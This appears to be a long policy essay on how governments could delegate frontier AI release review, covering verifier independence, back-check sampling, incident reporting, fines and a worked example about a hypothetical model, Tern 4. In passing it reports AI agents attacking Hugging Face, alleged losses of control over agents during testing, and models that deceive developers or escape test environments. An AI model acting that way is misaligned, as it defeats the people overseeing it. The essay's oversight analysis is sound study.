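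Congress would have to be especially careful if it combined delegation with protection from lawsuits. If a unit inside Tern Labs could issue the federal certificate, and the certificate barred claims by injured people, the company could in effect exempt itself from liability. A clause that preserved ordinary lawsuits would prevent this. Congress could also limit the protection to risks that the agency itself had reviewed with full information, which would give developers a reason to disclose bad test results.

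## The checks that delegated release review would need

A law can satisfy the courts and still let a company approve its own dangerous models, because an agency may lawfully accept every recommendation it receives. Congress would have to add checks to prevent this, and the failures at Boeing, the German banks and Gujarat's factories suggest which ones. Suppose Congress gives an agency the power to approve frontier releases, and the agency authorises a review unit inside Tern Labs to make most of the findings on its behalf. A licensed private verifier would need most of the same checks as this unit.

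### Standards and reserved decisions

A reviewer who also writes the standard can pass almost any model, so the agency should define "real help" before Tern Labs' unit sees any results. Instead of relying on the unit's opinion, the agency could require an experiment in which 20 people with no security training get access to Tern 4 and a practice network. The model would fail if any of them broke in within two days. The unit could run the test but could not set the passing result.

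ARI would let developers contribute to the standards but not write them. The agency could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but it could never lower the margin of safety. This would stop a developer from loosening its rules because a rival had. It would also make an early mistake hard to correct, because a developer asking for a looser rule would have to show that the public would be just as safe.

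If developers know a test, they may also train their models to pass it. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests. An agency could also change the practice network for each review.

The agency should make the release decision itself for the first model to reach a new level of danger, because no standard for that level will exist yet. The FAA does the same with unproven technology. Under this rule, the agency would have decided whether OpenAI could release Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. The agency could then have written a standard for later models at that level and delegated those reviews. It should also reserve any decision to publish a frontier model's weights, since nobody can recall them after publication. These reserved decisions act as the cap in the theory of delegation.

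Tern Labs could avoid the cap by rating Tern 4 just below the new level. The agency therefore has to run its own short classification test on every model. The UK's AI Security Institute took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had spent five months building the test.

### Access to models and records

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Much of the case concerns the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He says the company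 answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The courts have yet to test these allegations, but the allegations do show how weak an investigator's position can be when it has to ask for records after something has gone wrong. An agency that delegates has an advantage because the company wants something from it, so the agency can make access a condition of the delegation and treat a missing record as a failed finding. For example, if Tern Labs withheld the logs of ten attacks, the agency would count all ten as successful.

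The condition should cover the version of Tern 4 that rarely refuses requests, the training records, interviews with staff, and models that Tern Labs uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, so a review limited to products about to go on sale would have missed those models. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

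If the agency has wide access, a spy inside it could learn about every developer's unreleased models. Officials can reduce that risk by testing on the developer's own computers. A company might also bury an important result among 50,000 pages of records. ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and the agency could require that officer to sign a short list of the worst results.

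### Appointing and paying reviewers

After the 2020 aviation reform, the FAA approved Boeing's new designees, but Boeing's managers could still influence their salaries. An AI agency should approve the members of Tern Labs' unit and control their pay. Tern Labs would pay a fixed amount each year into a fund run by the agency, and the fund would pay the reviewers. The reviewers would also have to give up any Tern Labs shares, since a profitable launch could be worth more to them than several years' salary.

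ARI proposes a similar fund for private verifiers. Its proposal would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer, rotate verifiers, and restrict staff from moving between verifiers and the developers they examine. Once enough verifiers exist, two would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. If their findings differed markedly, the government would review them. Using two verifiers costs twice as much as using one, and two who trained at the same company might make the same mistake.

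Illinois has adopted a weaker version of these rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor's pay may not depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But, as in Gujarat's old system, the developer chooses the auditor, who may want to please the developer to win next year's contract.

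### The OpenAI dismissals

Independent pay does not help a reviewer whom the company can dismiss. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

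OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

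In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it named METR one of its four embedded assessors.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, especially if those secrets would help an attacker. But staff who don't know what their dismissed colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

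California's whistleblower rules might not have protected Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The law's special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Korbak and Balesni may well qualify, but Wang's position is less clear. Winshell (2025) objected in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

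SB 53 also protects employees' disclosures only if they reasonably believe that their information shows a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

An employee who qualifies has a strong position in court. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block the dismissal must also consider whether the firing would deter colleagues from speaking up.

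A delegation law should add the agency's accredited evaluators to that list and give reviewers a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Tern Labs could cut off a reviewer's access to its systems immediately, but it would have to send the agency written reasons within 24 hours. The fund would keep paying the reviewer while an official heard both sides and decided within 30 days whether to uphold the dismissal. Under this process, someone outside OpenAI would have seen the evidence in its case. The drawback is that a reviewer who really had leaked secrets would receive another month's pay.

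A company could still get rid of its reviewers by reorganising. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has broken up three safety teams (superalignment, AGI readiness and preparedness). A company may have a good reason to reorganise, but the delegation should lapse if Tern Labs closes or shrinks its review unit without the agency's consent.

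### Back-checks

If 5% of the unit's findings are faulty and the agency repeats a random sample of *n* findings, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. Checking 20 findings therefore gives a 64% chance of catching at least one fault, and checking 45 gives a 90% chance.

Each release involves hundreds of small findings, for example that the 37th attack failed, that a certain safeguard was on, or that the testers used the right version of the model. The agency can check a sample of these before the launch, as long as Tern Labs does not know which ones it will choose. If the agency treated each release as a single finding instead, it could never check enough of them, because at four major releases a year, Tern Labs would take five years to produce 20.

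Back-checks are especially good at exposing large deceptions. If Tern Labs reported four successful attacks when there were 40, 36 of the 196 recorded failures would be false. Checking 20 of the 196 at random would have a more than 98% chance of exposing at least one false record. The agency should read the stored transcripts as well as repeat the attacks, because a model may answer the same request differently the second time.

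These figures assume that the agency recognises every fault it examines. If it recognised only half, it would need to check 91 findings instead of 45 for a 90% chance of catching a fault. Random sampling can also miss the most important finding, so the agency should always check the few that could change the decision.

The checks would cost little compared with a frontier launch. If each check took one examiner two days, 45 checks would take 90 working days. IFP estimated the full cost of a government employee at about $350,000 a year, so the work would cost roughly $140,000. Finding nine qualified people who are free for the same two weeks would be harder than paying for them.

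### Incident reports and published reasons

A review before launch cannot find every problem, so the agency also needs to hear quickly about failures afterwards. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's ordinary deadline is shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

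Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly, as one involving death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, it would probably count only under the deception clause. Many of the 80 incidents that Bonta alleges might not count. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also say that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

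A delegation law should also cover near misses, including any escape from a test environment. Developers would then file many more reports, and officials might overlook a serious one among hundreds of trivial ones. A one-page form with a severity rating would help. Victims also need a way to report, because developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. California provides a way for victims to report. Under ARI's plan, either an incident report or a whistleblower's complaint could prompt a special examination.

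Published reasons let people outside the agency notice if it becomes lenient. For Tern 4, the agency would publish the standard, the number of attacks, how many succeeded, and how it settled any disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making ratings public, sharing some findings only with the developer, and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. They want these boundaries fixed from the start because secrecy tends to spread when its limits are undefined. Even a careful summary may show attackers which safeguards are weakest, so the agency may sometimes have to delay publication until the developer fixes them.

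### Penalties

Suppose Tern Labs would gain $200 million by launching early without approval, and the agency catches one in four such violations. The expected fine is then a quarter of the actual fine, so a fine deters the company only if it exceeds $800 million.

The maximum fines in current state laws are far below this. New York originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have tied penalties to the cost of computing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The table uses an assumed computing cost of $1 billion for Tern 4.

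| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Expected fine if caught one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| New York, before the amendment | $10 million, then $30 million | $2.5 million, then $7.5 million |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million, then $300 million | $25 million, then $75 million |

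The state laws penalize missing reports, false statements and breaches of a company's own framework. They do not penalize releasing a model without approval. A state might find several violations in one launch, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so it would need to find 800 to reach $800 million.

If back-checks and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to four in five, the fine needed would fall to $250 million. The law could also set the fine at a multiple of what the company gained, though a small developer might go bankrupt before paying it. Suspending sales is another strong deterrent. If Tern 4 earned $10 million a day, an 80-day suspension would cost Tern Labs $800 million in sales, but it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

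Harsh penalties give companies a reason to hide bad news, so the heaviest penalties should be for concealment, and a company that promptly reports its own failure should face little or no penalty. ARI applies this principle to developers' reports on automated AI research, where nobody would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone.

### Halting a model and withdrawing the delegation

ARI's 72-hour emergency order could cover a model in development or internal use as well as one on sale, and it could require a specific repair instead of a full shutdown. The agency should be able to halt the public version of Tern 4 while leaving the hospitals' version running. It should also make Tern Labs rehearse a recall before launch, so that if the company took nine hours to switch off a test copy, everyone would know about the problem before April.

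Withdrawing the delegation addresses a different problem, an unreliable reviewer. The agency would need a rule it could apply without a long argument. For example, it might take back the review of a subject such as cybersecurity whenever it found three or more faults in a sample of 45. A reviewer with a true fault rate of 1% would lose its authority by chance only about 1% of the time. The agency would catch a reviewer with a 10% rate 84% of the time, but one with a 5% rate only 39% of the time, so it should also combine results from several releases.

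The agency can withdraw delegation in steps. It might first double its back-checks, then make the cyber findings itself while the unit continues with biology, and finally close the unit. At each step it should re-examine the unit's recent approvals. The FAA likewise took back only some of Boeing's powers.

The FAA had inspectors to exercise the powers it took back. If an AI agency had nobody to take over from Tern Labs' unit, withdrawing the unit's authority would stop every Tern Labs release, and customers and politicians would press officials to restore it. Tern Labs would know this, so the threat would not worry the company much.

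### Appeals and the agency's own staff

Developers need a quick appeal, since a wrong refusal can cost them a model generation's sales. Tern Labs could ask an official who had not worked on the review to decide the appeal within five days, and could then go to court. It would have to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

If only developers could appeal, reviewers would become more lenient over time. A reviewer who refuses a model may have to defend the decision, but nobody challenges an approval, because the people a bad one might harm usually don't know about it. Any member of the review unit should therefore be able to refer an approval to the agency before it takes effect, without a manager's consent. A stubborn reviewer could use this to delay every launch, so the agency should have to answer within a few days.

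All these checks depend on officials who can recognise a bad finding. ARI would have the government permanently keep a share of the ordinary examinations in every area of risk, along with the power to settle disagreements between examiners, inspect private verifiers' work and write standards for new dangers.

ARI lists five areas: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Assigning two examiners to each area at each of five developers would take 50 people. At $350,000 each, they would cost $17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's budget. Fewer people would be needed if each specialist worked on several developers' models, but then two launches in the same month would strain the agency.

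### One release from filing to recall

Tern Labs wants to launch Tern 4 on 1 March. On 1 February it gives the agency a fixed copy of the model, a version that rarely refuses requests, and all its test records. Agency staff run their own classification tests for four days. They conclude that Tern 4 is at a level of danger that has a standard, so the review unit can make the findings.

From 5 to 14 February, the unit attacks the safeguards 200 times and records four successes. It also gives 20 volunteers two days to break into the practice network. None succeeds, so Tern 4 passes under the agency's standard. On 15 February, the unit files 600 findings, and the agency selects 45 of them at random.

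One of the 45 is wrong because the unit recorded an attack as a failure when the transcript shows that it produced usable code. A single fault does not trigger withdrawal, but the agency reads the other 199 transcripts and finds no others.

The agency has meanwhile run the volunteer test with 20 people of its own, and one of them broke in. On 22 February Tern Labs objects that this volunteer was not unskilled, because they once took an evening course on running an office network. The standard excludes people with "security training" but does not mention courses like this one. An official who took no part in the review hears both sides and decides on 25 February that the volunteer counts. A reasonable person could have decided the other way, but the official, unlike Tern Labs, does not earn more if Tern 4 goes on sale.

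Tern 4 has therefore failed the test for public release. Tern Labs could appeal, but it expects a repair to be faster. The ruling does not affect sales to known customers, so hospitals and power companies get the model on 1 March as planned. The company adds a filter that blocks the five successful attacks, and the unit repeats its tests. None of 200 new attacks succeeds, and none of 20 new volunteers breaks in. This evidence is still limited, because zero out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%.

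The agency repeats another sample, finds no faults, and approves the public version on 8 March. It publishes the results and the reasons for its ruling on the volunteer. At $10 million a day, Tern Labs has postponed up to $70 million in sales.

On the evening of 9 April, a user posts the trick that defeats the safeguards every time. Tern Labs limits Tern 4 to known customers that night and reports the incident the next morning. The agency confirms that the trick works and issues a 72-hour order barring the company from reopening public access until officials have tested a fix. Tern Labs supplies a fix on 12 April, it passes, and the agency lifts the order the same day without having to go to court.

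Officials then check whether the unit should have found the trick in February. The records show that it had tried something similar and reported the failure correctly, so it keeps its authority. The agency adds the trick to the tests for every developer.

### If the government stays weak

An agency with a dozen examiners could not run this system. It would probably accept Tern Labs' own classification of its models, replicate too few findings, and hesitate to withdraw a delegation it could not replace. Its power to halt a model would still be useful, but it would have to rely on others to tell it when to act.

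Checks that do not require officials to judge a model would be more reliable. Clerks can assign verifiers by lottery and pay them from a fund. A law can give accredited evaluators a direct right of access, protect employees who talk to them, and set deadlines for incident reports. It can also require developers to publish how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, so universities, rivals and journalists can look for suspicious results. The agency could hire universities to repeat some of the tests, as Gujarat's regulator and the researchers did with engineering colleges.

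SB 53 already relies on disclosure. Singer and colleagues describe it as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. But California will have trouble verifying those claims until it strengthens its capacity for evaluation.

A weak agency should not approve releases, because its approval would reassure customers and perhaps juries without adding real scrutiny. It would do better to let developers release models on their own authority, with ordinary liability for the consequences. It could then take over approvals one subject at a time, perhaps starting with cybersecurity, where it can test models on simulated networks without relying on the developer's word.

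## Whether governments would give up the decision

Governments may keep control of release decisions even where delegation would work well, or give it up where it would not. Their choice will depend partly on what politicians and officials gain or lose by making release decisions themselves. Political scientists have studied this mainly in the US Congress, which can write detailed rules itself or leave the details to an agency.

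### Why legislators delegate

Fiorina's *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982) examines why Congress sets up agencies when it could pass laws for courts to enforce. He found four explanations in earlier research. Legislators may believe that agencies do the job better, want to avoid the political consequences of regulating directly, favour administrators for ideological reasons, or be unsure how regulation will work out. He drew no firm conclusions about which mattered most.

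If Congress itself cleared Tern 4 and criminals used the model against a hospital, voters would know to blame Congress. Hill (2015) reports in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that people in earlier experiments could shift blame to someone acting for them, even someone with no real power. Those experiments measured blame for unfair divisions of money, so the effect may be weaker after a disaster.

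Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tested a fuller theory on 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They compared Congress to a company that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress needs time and expertise to write detailed rules itself, but an agency that writes them may pursue aims Congress does not share.

They measured the share of each law's main provisions that left a choice to the executive branch. They then reduced that share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law imposed, such as time limits, reports and appeals. For example, an AI law that left choices to the Commerce Department in 20 of its 40 main provisions would start at 50%. If it imposed seven kinds of constraint, its score would be halved to 25%. The average law scored 18%, and only nine laws scored above 50%.

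Congress gave the executive more discretion on complex subjects. It gave about four percentage points less discretion when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Over the period, Congress continued to delegate about as often but added more constraints.

Airline safety is one of Epstein and O'Halloran's examples of a subject that Congress prefers to delegate. It needs technical expertise, and politicians get little credit for safe flights but a lot of scrutiny after a crash. Frontier AI is similar in both respects. But Epstein and O'Halloran also assume that Congress and the president want much the same thing from airline safety and that failures are easy to detect, and neither is true of AI in 2026.

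The theory also concerns delegation to public agencies rather than companies. It gives Congress a reason to let the Commerce Department decide whether Tern 4 can be released, but the department would need a separate reason to pass that decision on to Tern Labs. The FAA delegated to Boeing because it lacked the staff to do the work itself. An AI agency might do the same, though its aims would probably differ more from Tern Labs' than from those of Congress.

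### Why officials hold on to a veto

Governments have a strong reason to control models that affect national security. In early December 2026, the NSA urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. Days later, Euronews' *Should governments, not AI firms, decide how to handle AI risks?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman wanted the US government to decide how AI companies handle flaws in cryptography. The NSA has its own cryptographers, so a lack of expertise is a weak reason to leave this decision with developers. Altman's request also suggests that companies sometimes want to hand a dangerous decision to the government, perhaps partly to avoid blame if it goes wrong.

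The power to stop a release also gives officials leverage over companies, including leverage to make them go faster. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump threatened the leading developers with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The accord he signed with them that month let them meet to agree on safety standards. The next morning, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. Austin argues that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest. An administration that permanently gave up its power over releases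 would lose some of this leverage.

Fear of blame is a less reliable guide to what governments would do. An official who could have stopped Tern 4 would face hard questions after an attack, but so would one who had let Tern Labs decide. In the summer of 2026 the administration avoided much of this problem by influencing releases while denying that it approved them. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports an official's denial to CNBC. If a release had gone badly, officials could have said the company had decided.

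### How four governments divide the decision

The table shows who holds each part of release authority when a developer launches a model to the public.

| Government | Standard | Testing | Decision | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer, though officials set the threshold for review | Developer, and CAISI by agreement | Developer, sometimes under official pressure | Developer, or the Commerce Department through export controls |
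| China | Government | Developer or a firm it hires | Government, by accepting or refusing a filing | Government |
| United Kingdom | Developer | Developer, and AISI by agreement | Developer | Developer |
| European Union | Developer, under the Code of Practice | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Developer | Developer or Commission |

China's rules come closest to a licence. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must accept the filing before a public launch. The regulator can demand an explanation of the training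 data and algorithms, and can order a company to suspend its service.

The Chinese government nevertheless lets companies do much of the testing. Technical requirements published in February 2024 allow a company to assess its own service or hire an outside firm. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. Under the requirements, companies should also watch for help with malware and biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for either.

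China's control is also limited. The measures do not cover models that only the developer's staff use, and it is doubtful that they cover publishing weights for download. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Chinese startups made most of the best open models. China has the strictest control over public launches, but it may have much less control over open-weight releases, which nobody can undo.

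The British government has never claimed the power to decide whether a frontier model is released. In the November 2023 paper that introduced its AI Safety Institute (now AISI), the government said that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still depends on developers' consent.

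Developers do much of the testing in all four places, but the three governments that can take a model off the market have kept that power. Britain has built a strong testing office without claiming a veto, so a government that gains expertise does not automatically claim a veto.

### What developers would hand over

Developers also differ over which parts of the release decision they would let government have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Anthropic would let government block a release, Google prefers to certify its own models, and OpenAI's *Public Policy Agenda* does not address whether CAISI could halt a release.

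Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator license the most capable models before deployment. Meta rejects review before release, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials could learn a lot about a model this way without gaining any say over its launch.

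A government would therefore find developers willing to help it with testing, but some developers would oppose a government veto over releases.

### What the public wants

American voters would probably dislike a law that left the decision to developers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 45% of those surveyed had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had some or a lot. It also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

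In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the same week, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In an earlier poll of 1,005 registered voters, from January, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).

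None of these questions covered who should make the final decision on a release. "Independent safety standards" could come from an agency, a licensed verifier or even an industry body with enough outside members. The results suggest that delegating to the companies themselves would do little to protect politicians from blame, because most voters already distrust the companies. Delegating to private verifiers may not protect them much either. Olson notes that many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that critics see METR as too close to Anthropic.

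Wording also changes the answers. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one or the other. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults a week earlier asked about the speed of AI research without mentioning safety, and 55% wanted it to stop or slow down. The CBS figure was 68% among Democrats and 41% among Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A Republican president therefore faces less pressure from his own voters than the national totals suggest.

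### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. They can then hold hearings, issue subpoenas and propose a larger budget for CAISI. A law that gives the government a veto over releases would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. The three main bills have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

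Epstein and O'Halloran's results suggest that a divided government would pass a law that gives the executive less discretion and constrains it more. Democrats might insist on published standards, deadlines and court review before they trusted Trump's commerce secretary with a veto. They might also prefer private verifiers, whom the president cannot dismiss.

Some Democrats have nonetheless proposed to give the secretary broad powers, possibly because a law outlasts the president who signs it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. But the secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost at once, so Democrats would still have to trust Trump's appointee with the strongest part of the bill.

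### Two predictions

One prediction is that governments will hand over testing but never their veto over releases. The Chinese and European arrangements fit this prediction, and so does the American one in practice. Dividing the work this way also makes political sense, because testing is expensive and technical, while a veto is easy to keep and gives officials leverage. Governments could still bind themselves by law to accept a verifier's certificate, but they have shown little sign of wanting to.

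The opposite prediction is that governments will keep the veto in name but lack the knowledge to use it. CAISI's small budget and changes of leadership support this view. So does the Fable 5 directive, which officials issued after Amazon researchers, not government testers, found the problem. Britain's testing office is stronger than the unstable American one, but Britain, unlike the United States, has no way to block a model.

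But relying on outsiders to raise the alarm does not prove that a government has lost control. Epstein and O'Halloran describe earlier research on "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress waits for affected groups to complain instead of constantly inspecting agencies. This takes Congress little effort, and it works well if the people harmed know what happened. It would work badly for Tern 4 if the hospital never learned that criminals had used the model, or if the first sign of trouble was a catastrophe.

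The two predictions can both be true. A government might let verifiers do all the testing, keep a legal veto, and gradually lose the ability to question what the verifiers report. On present evidence, the first is the safer prediction about what the law will be. The second is a serious risk for the United States, but the evidence is too limited to treat it as the likely outcome everywhere.

A better measure of whether a government has given up the decision than the number of refusals is how often a government test reveals something the developer missed and changes the release. A high approval rate proves as little here as it did in the FCC case, since even a careful agency that refused one model in ten would approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Epstein and O'Halloran describe the same problem in studies of Congress, where a lack of visible punishment is consistent with either perfect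 control or none.

### Events to watch in 2027

The first evidence should come early in the year, after the six companies' deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal standards. The White House task force also started a 120-day clock in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it should run out in early 2027. If the administration then relies on the auditors but keeps using its own power to restrict models, that would support the first prediction.

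The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the White House's testing framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If the framework became public, outsiders could check whether a bad test result has any fixed consequence.

| Event in 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Congress passes a law that uses private verifiers but lets an official block a release | Governments delegate testing and keep the veto |
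| China accepts more outside assessments but still requires a filing before launch | The same |
| CAISI's budget stays near $10 million while officials approve every major model | The veto exists mostly in name |
| Officials halt a model only after a rival, journalist or victim reports the danger | The same, if it happens repeatedly |
| CAISI finds a danger that the developer and its auditor missed, and the release changes | Officials can use the veto |
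| Britain passes a law that lets ministers block a release | Governments with expertise come to want a veto as well |
| Congress makes a verifier's or developer's approval final | Both predictions are wrong |

A change in CAISI's budget would be the easiest of these to observe, but money alone would not show that officials had learned to judge a model. The most informative event would be the government publicly refusing, on the basis of its own tests, a release that Tern Labs and its auditor both favoured. If later testing by others supported the refusal, the second prediction would look much weaker, at least for that government and that kind of danger.
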